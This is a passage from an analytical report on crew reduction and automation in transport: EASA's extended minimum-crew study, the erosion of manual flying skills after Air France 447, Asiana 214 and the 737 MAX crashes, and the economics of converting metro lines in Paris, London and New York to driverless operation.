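The newer proposal, extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), would do away with relief pilots. An airliner would carry two pilots, and one would rest during cruise while the other flew alone. Single-pilot operations, a later possibility, would have one pilot fly alone from takeoff to landing. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, requires both to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. It currently requires two pilots at the controls of all passenger jets and any other commercial passenger aircraft with more than nine seats.

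Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault asked EASA to allow one pilot during cruise, according to AviTrader's *Single-pilot commercial flights on hold until at least 2030*. EASA considered barring pilots with certain medical conditions or too few flying hours from being alone in the cockpit. Airbus was also working on Dragonfly, an advanced automation project. But Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects such projects to remain at the research stage for some years because they lack regulatory support.

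Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) are expected to save labour by letting two pilots take turns to rest on a long flight that now needs three or four. But the airline could send fewer pilots only if regulators also relaxed the limits on how long a two-person crew may work. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, found no sign that EASA planned to do this. Under the existing limits, they expected eMCO to bring equipment and training costs but no economic benefit.

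The unions make two claims about money that are hard to reconcile. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, an information paper by international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA), calls eMCO an attempt to reduce labour costs but also predicts that it would raise operators' costs. Both claims could be true if manufacturers and airlines have misjudged the savings. ALPA's 2019 report accepted that there might be savings but argued that the safety risks outweighed them, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *ALPA Report Rejects Single-Pilot Crew Concept* (2019).

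The airlines' position is less clear. Their trade association, IATA, joined the group that advised EASA's researchers. At a workshop in February 2024, its representative stressed that a pilot woken in an emergency might need about 35 minutes to think clearly (Ferraiuolo, 2024, *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting*).

### What the NLR–DLR study found

EASA commissioned the research from a group led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, with DLR, its German counterpart. The researchers listed the tasks of a two-person crew and the events that might disturb a flight, from a medical emergency to an engine failure, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in two Airbus simulators. In the experiments, one pilot flew alone for up to two and a half hours, including the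 time the resting pilot needed to wake up and get a briefing.

The experiments were small, with about ten crews planned for each task. For the sleep tests, pilots started at midnight and entered the simulator at about five or six in the morning, so that they would be tired enough to sleep. Nobody acted out a pilot's collapse, so the findings on incapacitation rest on other evidence.

In one older simulator study, pilots took 30 seconds to 4 minutes, averaging 90 seconds, to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. Zon and Roelen found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Sensors attached to the body may be accurate, but pilots are unlikely to accept them. Software could look for odd inputs, but a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for long periods in cruise. A flight attendant could check on the pilots every 15 minutes, but that may be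 too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

Complete and sudden incapacitation is rare. Zon and Roelen put its probability for pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, presumably per flight hour. If so, 1,000 eMCO flights a day with five hours of solo flying on each would lead to about two cases a year of a lone pilot being incapacitated, or fewer if the pilots were younger. The autopilot would probably keep the aircraft stable, but a sleeping colleague would have to wake and take over.

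People think less clearly for a while after waking, an effect researchers call sleep inertia. In earlier laboratory tests on people who weren't pilots, it lasted up to 35 minutes. The simulator crews handled an engine fire about as well after an interrupted rest as without one, but with so few crews, a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Pilots found it hard to follow a rule that kept them out of decisions while they recovered, and they thought it especially unrealistic for a captain. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask.

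In 80% of the crews, pilots left alone at the controls reported high fatigue, and several thought they had briefly dozed off. The early-morning timing must have contributed, although long-haul crews do fly at such hours. Zon and Roelen could not say whether pilots would be more or less tired over a whole flight, since each would also get more chances to rest.

Cross-checking was the hardest function to replace. In one simulated medical emergency, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody caught the error until the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software can check predictable actions, but Zon and Roelen found nothing that could check all of a pilot's decisions. Toilet breaks were another problem, because the lone pilot has to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours and healthy pilots need a break about every two hours.

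The report concluded in June 2025 that eMCO "can currently not be demonstrated" to be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. That is weaker than finding it dangerous. The researchers couldn't judge how well the manufacturers' planned systems would work because the manufacturers hadn't given them the details. EASA also limited the conclusion to current cockpit designs.

### The postponed decision

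EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 five months earlier, in a plan published on 21 January 2025, as Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. The June conclusion therefore supported the delay but did not cause it, though EASA may have known the findings in January. Gilbert also notes in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that the conclusion was no surprise.

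EASA is now concentrating on a "smart cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and monitor whether pilots are alert, performing well or incapacitated. Airlines would first use these systems with two pilots at the controls. This could supply some of the missing evidence, such as whether an alarm detects a drowsy pilot as quickly as a colleague does, though it can't show how a pilot behaves after two hours alone.

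EASA extended its existing safety strategy by a year to cover 2026. Its *Addendum to EPAS Vol I (2023-2025)* says that a fully revised plan should appear towards the end of 2026 and apply from 2027. That revision gives EASA an early chance to reconsider the 2030 date.

The unions IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA took their case to the 2025 Assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets global aviation standards. In a paper submitted for information, they argued that new technology should support two pilots without replacing either, and that young pilots learn much of their job by flying beside experienced ones. The paper represents their views, not ICAO's.

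### Did passengers' caution matter?

Passengers had some opportunity to avoid smaller crews, because in the 1970s some American airlines flew the 737 with three people in the cockpit and others with two. They seem to have rarely done so. By 1980 jets with two-person crews made 42% of scheduled airline passenger departures in the United States. Few passengers probably knew how many people were in the cockpit, so this is weak evidence of what they wanted.

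Passengers were also largely absent when others debated the question. The 16 parties that testified to the 1981 task force included airlines, manufacturers, unions and a retired general, but no passengers' association, although members of the public could send letters. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists the main groups consulted for the European study as regulators, pilots, airlines, air traffic controllers, air navigation providers and manufacturers. EASA also asked the researchers to stop promoting their website and kept them away from public conferences because the subject was sensitive.

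Passengers' caution may still have an indirect effect. McLucas and colleagues argued that airlines had no interest in unsafe crews, because accidents would destroy public confidence and discourage people from flying. ALPA now appeals to the public through its "Safety Starts with 2" campaign. Even if a poll found that most people wanted two pilots, airlines would not know how many would pay a higher fare for the second.

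### Why the two attempts ended differently

Neither set of evidence settled the safety question, so the outcome depended heavily on which side had to prove its case. Both times it was the side that wanted to change the existing rule. In 1981 two-person jets were already legal and common, and the unions couldn't show that a third person would make flying safer. Two pilots were the legal minimum in 2025, when the manufacturers failed to show that leaving one alone would be just as safe.

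There was also much more evidence about two-person crews in 1981 than there is about eMCO now. The 1981 task force could draw on 19 million departures because airlines had flown small jets with two people since the mid-1960s. The closest practice to eMCO in today's two-pilot cockpits is controlled rest, in which one pilot naps for at most 45 minutes. The solo periods planned for eMCO are about three times as long.

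The third crew member mostly managed the aircraft's systems, which machines could be built to do. The two remaining pilots could still check each other, and either could take over if the other fell ill. Under eMCO, machines would also have to check the pilot who is flying, and the other pilot might be asleep when needed to take over.

The possible loss is also far larger than the saving. Suppose an airline saves $3,000 a flight by leaving out a relief pilot, and a crash would cost it $3 billion. The saving is worth the risk only if leaving out the pilot adds less than one crash per million flights. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 million flights without such a crash, or about eight years at 1,000 flights a day. If ten crews all cope perfectly in a simulator, that rules out only failure rates above 26% at the same confidence level.

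The unions had more direct power in the first episode because they could strike against a single airline over its crew size. ALPA opposes eMCO just as firmly, but EASA's two-pilot rule would block it even if every union agreed. The rule also applies equally to all European airlines.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, called the discussion "far from over" in a statement carried in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. If a large regulator elsewhere approved eMCO and relaxed its limits on working hours, airlines there could compete on long-haul routes with fewer pilots per flight. That would give European airlines a stronger commercial reason to press EASA for the same permission.

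## Manual flying practice after accidents linked to automation

Keeping two pilots in the cockpit helps only if they can fly the aircraft when the automation stops, and they get little practice. The FAA estimated that crews use automation for 90% of flight time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. Pilots still have the authority to take over at any moment, but their manual flying skills can fade even if the rules stay the same.

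Investigators called for more manual flying practice after the crashes of Air France 447 in 2009 and Asiana 214 in 2013. Regulators have since required pilots to do more of it in simulators, but have mostly only encouraged it on ordinary flights.

### Why airlines prefer the autopilot

An autopilot saves fuel by holding speed and altitude more precisely than a person can, and it frees the pilots to watch the weather and plan the descent. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert to airlines, says these systems have also improved safety. Some airspace procedures require an autopilot. The alert suggests practising manual flying outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft may cross only 1,000 feet apart, but airliners spend most of a long flight there. Long-haul pilots have the fewest chances to practise because long-haul work involves few take-offs and landings, and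 several pilots share them.

Airlines came to rely on the autopilot largely because they learned from experience that it was reliable. But its record is little evidence of how well pilots would fly without it after years of watching it fly.

Suppose an airline with 4,000 pilots and 300,000 flights a year gives each pilot an extra simulator session of manual flying practice, at $1,000 a session, or $4 million a year. Suppose also that one flight in 10 million would otherwise end in a crash that such practice might prevent, and that a crash again costs the airline $3 billion. The expected loss is then $90 million a year, so the sessions pay for themselves if they prevent one such crash in 22. But the airline would have such a crash only once in 33 years on average, so it can't judge from its own record whether the sessions work.

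### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain was resting, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

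*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigator BEA, reconstructs the next four minutes from the flight recorders. The aircraft needed only moderate inputs to stay level, but the co-pilot at the controls moved his stick almost from stop to stop to correct the roll, and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. By then the left-hand speed display was working again, after 29 seconds of wrong readings. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, with its nose still 16 degrees up, and everyone on board died.

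The co-pilots realised they had lost their speed readings but never began the procedure for that failure. BEA thinks the co-pilot at the controls may have feared he was flying too fast, and may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. The flight director, a pair of bars on his display that shows where to point the nose, may also have misled him, because at times it indicated that he should raise it.

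The stall warning was badly designed for this situation. It stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the system then rejected as invalid a measurement that the warning depended on. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back, and at least twice he seems to have reacted by pulling up again.

Neither co-pilot had trained in manual flying at high altitude. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, in sessions where they knew the warning was coming. That training met the regulations. In the previous six months, the co-pilot at the controls had logged 368 flying hours, 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes at each take-off and landing, he got less than three hours of practice in half a year, none of it near cruising altitude. The other co-pilot had not landed an A330 for 11 weeks before the trip, so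 he took the controls on the outward flight to keep his rating valid.

BEA recommended that EASA require regular practice in flying by hand near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. It also asked EASA and the FAA to consider requiring a display of the angle at which the wings meet the air, which the A330's pilots could not see directly.

A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the 2009 Paris-Rio crash in 2023, but an appeal court convicted both in May 2026. The presiding judge called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Part of the case against Air France was that it had not trained its crews for iced-up probes, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). The court fined each company €225,000, the legal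 maximum, which is too little to affect an airline's training budget. Both companies said they would appeal.

### Asiana 214

Four years after the Air France crash, on 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in good visibility. The captain flying was new to the 777, and his instructor was supervising a trainee for the first time. They let the aircraft get too high. To descend faster, the trainee selected an autopilot mode that instead started a climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD. The autothrottle would normally have kept up the speed, but it does not control speed in HOLD, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed that the mode had changed.

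*Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), by the NTSB, the American accident investigator, describes the rest of the approach. At 500 feet the speed was correct but had been dropping rapidly, the engines were idling, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute when it needed about 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing then. They became aware of the low speed at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. The aircraft hit a seawall, and three of the 307 people aboard died.

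The trainee had misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle work together, and had switched off the automatic speed control without realising it. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the approach, but it also listed the systems' complexity, and their poor explanation in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, as contributing causes. Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* reports that Boeing disagreed, pointing out that the system had made more than 55 million safe landings. That record is strong evidence that the system seldom causes trouble, but much weaker evidence about what pilots do when they misunderstand it, because most of those landings didn't test their understanding.

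Asiana's policy was to use automation as fully as possible, and the airline did not encourage manual flying with passengers aboard. The NTSB thought that with more manual practice in the 777 during training, the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. It called for more manual flying at Asiana, simpler automation, and better training in how the automation works. The FAA had urged airlines to promote manual flying six months before the crash.

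### Which skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how much manual flying skill airline pilots keep. Sixteen pilots flew routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with the automation on, then by hand, and also by hand without the flight director's guidance. The researchers recorded significant errors in speed, altitude and course, and asked the pilots what they were thinking about.

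The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. How well they kept these skills seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that, in a companion study, pilots' minds sometimes wandered in quiet periods, although designers had expected automation to give them more time to think ahead.

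Sixteen pilots are too few to detect a moderate decline, and pilots who know that researchers are grading them are probably more alert than a crew on an ocean crossing. But the result fits the Asiana crash, where the main problem was that none of the crew knew what the autothrottle was doing. It fits Air France 447 less well. That crew misdiagnosed the problem, but the co-pilot also handled the aircraft poorly. He may not have lost a skill, since he had never trained in manual flying at that altitude.

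If Casner and colleagues are right, a pilot who switches off the autopilot on a clear day and follows the flight director to the runway is mostly practising the skills that pilots forget least. To practise the other skills, pilots also have to work out for themselves where they are and what the aircraft should do next.

### What regulators required, and whether anyone checked

In a non-binding alert in January 2013, the FAA asked airlines to give all their pilots chances to fly by hand, both in training and on ordinary flights. EASA published a similar bulletin that April, also non-binding.

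The FAA went further on simulator training in November 2013, when it adopted a rule that gave airlines until March 2019 to train pilots to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand at low speed and without reliable airspeed readings. The Air France crew had lost reliable airspeed readings. Congress had ordered stall training after another stall killed 50 people near Buffalo, New York, in 2009. In Europe, training to prevent and recover from a loss of control became part of airlines' recurrent programmes in 2016 and part of the training for new airline pilots at the end of 2019.

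An airline's competitors must meet these requirements too, but the advice about ordinary flights is voluntary. An airline that follows the advice accepts slightly less precise flying, and if a hand-flown approach goes wrong, the airline will have to explain why the autopilot was off.

Three years after the alert, the Transportation Department's auditors examined whether the FAA's efforts were working. They interviewed managers at nine airlines chosen at random from 81, according to Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016). AVweb's *FAA Rapped On Pilot Skills* reported that the FAA had not evaluated whether pilots were spending more time flying by hand, or determined how airlines should carry out the new requirements. The auditors also reviewed 19 simulator training plans, and only five specifically mentioned monitoring, which means watching the flight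 path, the automation and the other pilot, according to PBS's *Report government not ensuring airline pilots skills are sharp*.

Nine airlines are a small sample, but the more serious finding was that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often pilots flew by hand. Counting would not be technically hard, because flight recorders already log when the autopilot is on. Without a count, the FAA could not tell which airlines had followed the alert and which had ignored it.

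French authorities also had little evidence of fading flying skill before the Air France crash. They carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France, which made 350,000 flights. Only in-flight inspections could reveal a weak crew, and BEA noted that crews generally knew how to behave during them. These inspections had produced no specific comments to the airline. Air France had better evidence, because its own internal safety review had found that some of its long-haul pilots, and some of those trained from scratch for airline work, flew poorly.

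The auditors recommended that the FAA develop new guidance and standards to keep pilots from relying too heavily on automation. In November 2022 the FAA published an advisory circular on flight path management, which covers manual flying, the use of automation and monitoring. It is much more detailed than the alert, but it is still guidance and sets no minimum amount of manual flying on ordinary flights.

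### The 737 MAX training commitment

The airlines that bought the Boeing 737 MAX had a financial reason to want less training. If pilots of the older 737 could switch to the new model without simulator training, an airline could bring it into service sooner and more cheaply. Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective and a selling point, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

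In December 2011, Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX sold to Southwest Airlines, the first American customer, if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. AirInsight quoted the passage of the committee's report that describes these contract terms. CBS News put Boeing's possible cost under the contract at up to $400 million.

It was reasonable for Southwest to ask for protection against an unplanned expense, but the clause also gave the manufacturer a large stake in persuading the regulator that pilots did not need the training. There was a safety argument for keeping the two models alike, since pilots who fly both are less likely to confuse them, but it holds only if the pilots know about any differences that matter.

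One difference was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor. In 2016 an engineer who had watched a pilot struggle in a simulator asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly, but according to the committee, Boeing did not investigate such questions thoroughly. The FAA approved Boeing's request to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual hours after a redesign of the software was approved. Some buyers did want more training. Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, considered simulator sessions for its MAX pilots, but Boeing persuaded it not to hold them.

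In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed after a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. Both crews had the authority to override MCAS, but before the first crash Boeing had not told pilots that it existed.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and in January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training. That September, authorities and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met in London to review Boeing's proposed training, as Good Morning America reported. When the FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, it required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft. In these sessions, pilots practiced adjusting the aircraft's tail with a hand-turned wheel in case the automatic system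 failed. The FAA also required Boeing to change MCAS so that it compares two sensors and can't repeatedly push the nose down.

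## Driverless metros

Metro drivers can get out of practice just as pilots do. In *Automation in urban public transportation*, a presentation on the work of the Paris metro operator RATP, Brodeo (2016) warned that it is hard to keep drivers ready for the rare breakdown when their trains mostly run themselves. RATP and other operators have avoided this problem on some lines by running trains without drivers. This is easier for them than for an airline, because a train in trouble can stop and wait for help.

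The first driverless metro line opened in 1981, and by the end of 2023 trains ran without staff aboard on about 11% of the world's metro network by length. Caution explains a little of this slow spread, but the cost of rebuilding old lines and the long life of their equipment explain much more.

### The grades of automation

An international standard sorts metros into four grades of automation (GoA) by what the staff aboard still do. The table is based on the *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP).

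| Grade | Starts and stops the train | Closes the doors | Handles disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | Computer | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | Computer | Attendant | Attendant |
| GoA4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Even at GoA1, an automatic system brakes if the train goes too fast or passes a stop signal. At GoA2, the driver still watches the track, authorises each departure and handles unexpected events, according to RATP Group's *Vous faciliter la ville avec le métro automatique* (2026). By 1979, about 90% of the Paris network had automatic driving with a driver aboard, more than 30 years before RATP removed drivers from an existing line.

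GoA4 needs signalling that tracks every train's position. In the usual system, each train reports its position by radio, and a trackside computer sends back the point the train may not pass. The train's computer then calculates a speed from which the train can stop before that point. Brodeo reports that trains on Paris lines 1 and 14 can run 85 seconds apart, or 42 trains an hour.

The system also has to keep people off the track. In 2018, 77% of stations on GoA4 lines had platform screen doors, which open only when a train is in place. Most of the others relied on sensors that detect intruders. At curved platforms, the doors create a hazard that a driver would look out for: a passenger can get trapped between the closed platform doors and the train. On Line 1, RATP installed emergency release bars wherever the gap was too wide and added laser sensors at the ends of the Bastille platforms,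 according to *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* (Churchill, 2012).

Staff in a control room watch the trains through cameras and talk to passengers by intercom. According to Île-de-France Mobilités' *Comité ligne 1* (2012), a train on Line 1 brakes automatically when its system does not recognize a situation, and controllers cut the power to the line if they are in doubt. Stopping is only safe if passengers can get out, so the operator also needs a plan for evacuating a train with no staff aboard. Evacuation is much easier in a tunnel with a walkway beside the track.

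Brodeo puts a person's error rate at one in 1,000 hours, or one in 10,000 with good training, and an automated system's at less than one in a billion. The comparison makes automation look better than the evidence supports, because most human errors on a metro are harmless and nobody can have observed a rate of one in a billion hours on these lines. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 6,000 hours a year, would take 167 years to reach a billion hours. The actual record is more modest but still good, with no accidents on the automated lines in Paris by 2016.

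### How far GoA4 has spread

UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) counts 2,279 km of GoA4 line at the end of 2023, 67% of it in Asia-Pacific. Ten years earlier the total was 662 km, or 6% of metro length.

The share rose slowly partly because conventional metros were growing fast too. Between the end of 2013 and the end of 2020, the world's metros grew by 6,370 km and GoA4 lines by only 615 km, about a tenth as much. Over the next three years GoA4 grew by 1,002 km and metros as a whole by 3,161 km, so the ratio rose to almost a third. (A few of the GoA4 kilometres were conversions, which add nothing to total length.)

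Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* summarises a study by UITP itself and the consultancy Roland Berger, which gives only 1,686 km for 2023, or 9% of metro length. The most likely explanation for the lower figure is that the study used older data. UITP's yearly series has 1,720 km of GoA4 line at the end of 2021, which was also 9% of the total. Another possibility is that the study defined metros more narrowly, since UITP's larger figure includes some monorails and airport-style people movers.

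RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* puts the world total for 2025 at just over 2,300 km, about 1,000 km of it in China. RATP Dev, RATP's international arm, sells its services running such lines. Its total looks too low, because Riyadh's six driverless lines opened after UITP's count, and adding them to UITP's figure gives 2,455 km even without any other new lines. The Riyadh lines measure 176 km, according to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros (as of 2025)* (2025).

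UITP's forecasts have been both too low and too high. An early one, reported by the International Railway Journal, was for 2,200 km by 2025, and the world total passed that during 2023. In 2018, with 1,026 km in operation, UITP expected the total to triple by 2023. It slightly more than doubled, falling about 800 km short. UITP had added up confirmed projects, including over 1,200 km in mainland China by 2023. If RATP Dev's figure is right, China had still not built that much in 2025. UITP also expected in 2018 that the world total would exceed 3,800 km by 2028, but its later study with Roland Berger forecasts more than 3,400 km by 2030.

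Almost all of this growth is in new lines. In 2018, UITP expected conversions of existing lines to make up less than 7% of growth over the next decade, all of them in Europe. UITP's *Brownfield metro automations* describes full automation as a far less obvious choice for an existing line than for a new one. The builder of a new line can order straight platforms, suitable tunnels and trains without cabs from the start, but an operator converting a line has to work around what is already there, usually while passengers are still using it.

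### Paris Line 1

Line 1 is the oldest and busiest line of the Paris metro and carried about 725,000 passengers a day. RATP had run Line 14 without drivers since the line opened in 1998, so it had more than four years of experience when it began studying converting Line 1 in January 2003.

RATP chose to automate Line 1 because almost everything on it was due for replacement except the trains, which dated from 1997. RATP could move those trains to Line 4, whose own trains needed replacing, and buy trains without cabs for Line 1.

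The board approved the project in April 2004. Heavy work ran from September 2007 to April 2011, according to Île-de-France Mobilités' *L'opération d'automatisation de la ligne 1* (2012). Crews worked mostly at night, in about 13,500 operations, and RATP used a test track in Valenciennes to keep trials off the line. Driverless trains started carrying passengers in November 2011, alongside trains with drivers. RATP's *Metro line 1* dates full automation to 16 February 2013, ten years after the feasibility study began. Churchill, who directed the project, reports that the work forced only 0.7% of passengers to change their journeys.

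RATP paid the full €600 million for the conversion. That was only 4% more than replacing the line's equipment would have cost, according to ITS International's *Paris metro world first inaugurated today* (2012), so automation added about €23 million.

Brodeo says the investment pays for itself within 15 years. If it were only €23 million, that would require savings of €1.5 million a year, which is very little for a line that no longer needs drivers. RATP probably calculated the two figures on different bases. The extra cost may well have been higher than 4%, but RATP would have had to spend much of the €600 million anyway.

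The operator also reached agreement with its unions before it needed their cooperation. It began explaining the modernisation to more than 3,600 operating staff in 2002, then signed one agreement in July 2004 and two more in December 2007. Drivers could move to another line, retrain or take a job in the new system. By February 2012 RATP had added 42 operations supervisors and 16 line assistants. By then, 95% of the line's drivers were recently qualified, which suggests that most of the longer-serving ones had moved elsewhere. RATP planned to redeploy the newcomers as the driverless trains arrived.

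Service on Line 1 got worse before it got better. In 2010 and 2011 the line ran 91.5% of its planned peak-hour service. In November 2011, the first month that driverless trains ran alongside trains with drivers, the figure for peak-hour trains was 79.1%. In January 2012 the weekly figures ranged from 84% to 91%. But the new system proved useful on the evening of 9 January, when another line failed and Line 1 ran 32 trains instead of the scheduled 16 without needing 16 more drivers.

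Brodeo credits the conversion with a 30% increase in capacity over the longer run. RATP then converted Line 4, where driverless trains began running alongside driven ones in September 2022. The project finished in December 2023 and cost about €480 million, according to RailTech's *Paris metro line 4 fully embraces automation* (2024). RATP Dev says that peak service on Line 4 rose from 91% to 102% of the plan. Line 13 is due to follow by 2035.

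The operator reported these results, and not all of them came from removing the drivers. People on the track and passengers blocking train doors had caused 72% of the delays on Line 1. Platform doors prevent many of those delays whether or not the train has a driver.

Paris fits the definition of learning quite well. RATP had seen a driverless line work before it converted one with drivers. It also installed doors and sensors to do the driver's job of watching the platform, and these were in use before the drivers left.

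### London

The British government also wanted driverless trains on the London Underground. When Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, needed emergency funding during the pandemic, Prime Minister Boris Johnson called for driverless trains to be a condition of it. TfL analysed the idea in August 2020, and the analysis leaked that October.

It estimated the capital cost of GoA4 across the network at over £7 billion. Savings and extra revenue would recover only about a fifth of that, leaving a net cost of £5.6 billion, according to Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'*. No line would cover its costs over the life of the equipment.

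The tunnels are part of the problem. Line 1 in Paris runs close to the surface, with both tracks in one tunnel, short distances between stations and mostly straight platforms. London's deep lines have a narrow tunnel for each track, with no walkway, and some stations are far apart. Hawkins's *Driverless Trains on London Underground* summarises TfL's conclusion that such lines would probably still need an attendant on each train to help passengers and deal with problems. The attendant would be less qualified than a driver, but employing one would cancel most of the staff savings.

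Many platforms are also curved or at the wrong height. TfL assumed it would need moving plates to fill the gaps, and waiting for these to extend and retract would slow the trains. Where different types of train share tracks, platform doors would not line up with all of them. TfL expected passengers to benefit from level boarding and platform doors, but it could install both without removing the drivers.

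TfL found that conversion made more sense on lines already due for new trains or signals. On a hypothetical line, trains and signals cost €600 million and last 40 years, and driverless versions cost €100 million more but save €10 million a year. An operator that waits until the old equipment wears out recovers the extra cost in 10 years. Converting after only 20 years also means discarding equipment with half its life left, worth €300 million, which raises the payback period to 40 years, the full life of the new equipment.

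Aslef, the drivers' union, called driverless trains a "politically-driven fantasy", in BBC News' *Driverless trains 'poor value' says leaked TfL study*. The government still required London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, to continue work on them under a funding deal that ran until March 2024, according to The Engineer's *Funding settlement could add driverless trains to tracks*. TfL sent a team to Paris, and in October 2022 its commissioner, Andy Byford, said his counterparts there had told him they could not have justified the kind of retrofit the government wanted in London. London's deputy mayor added that tunnels would have to be widened to fit walkways and emergency access, as Barnet Post's *TfL rejects driverless trains* (2022) reported.

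After a change of government, Khan confirmed that the proposal would go no further (Railway Gazette, *Driverless London Underground trains are not viable, study finds*). He said it would cost billions of pounds per line (Cunningham, 2024, *TfL has officially axed plans for driverless tube trains in London*).

London does have driverless trains on the Docklands Light Railway, which opened in the 1980s with an attendant on each train. The line has straight, level platforms and far fewer passengers. Hawkins notes that at busy times the attendant now works from the control panel at the front, because crowding has made the service riskier. This is caution in the ordinary sense, since the operator responded to a safety problem by giving a person back some of the driver's role.

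### New York

Most New York subway trains carry a driver and a conductor, who operates the doors, and the city is still arguing about whether trains need both. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required two-person crews. Even after the veto, the subway's contract with the Transport Workers Union limited one-person operation, much as pilots' contracts once kept a third crew member in some airlines' 737s.

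A contract comes up for renegotiation every few years, when management can offer something in exchange for a change, as RATP did with its drivers. A law would have taken the question out of those talks. In both cases the union in effect holds a veto, and at a much lower grade of automation than GoA4.

### Why most metros still have drivers

Conversion cost explains London well, but new lines have nothing to convert, so it can't explain why most of the metro length opened between 2013 and 2020 was not GoA4. More than two-thirds of the metro length built since 2010 is in mainland China, where the first GoA4 line using domestic technology opened only in December 2017. By 2018 five Chinese firms offered GoA2 signalling. Once a domestic GoA4 system had proved itself, cities planned dozens of driverless lines. The limited supply of technology therefore probably explains much of the delay on new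 lines.

For existing lines, the best-supported explanation is the age of the equipment, which largely determines how much a conversion costs. RATP chose the first line to convert on this basis, and age separated the stronger cases from the weaker ones in TfL's analysis. Marseille's metro director told RATP Dev that his city chose automation because its system was reaching the end of its life. UITP says a conversion timed to coincide with the replacement of old equipment can pay back within a decade. More than 140 lines opened in the 1970s and 1980s, so many operators will face the choice soon.

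Unions can delay automation or raise its price, and in New York they have blocked even a smaller step than full automation. But France has strong transport unions and ranked third worldwide in 2023 for the length of its GoA4 lines. Aslef opposed driverless trains in London, though TfL's figures would have been reason enough to drop them even without a strike threat.

There is less evidence that passengers' fears matter. Brodeo reports that 98% of Line 1's passengers were satisfied after the conversion. The line drew 346 complaints in 2011, ten fewer than the year before, although driverless trains ran only in the last two months of that year. An engineering executive told RATP Dev that Americans can feel insecure on a train with no staff, and TfL thought that passengers preferred to have someone aboard. None of this shows that an operator kept its drivers because passengers would otherwise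 have stayed away. Most passengers couldn't easily act on that preference, since few routes have one metro line with drivers and another without.

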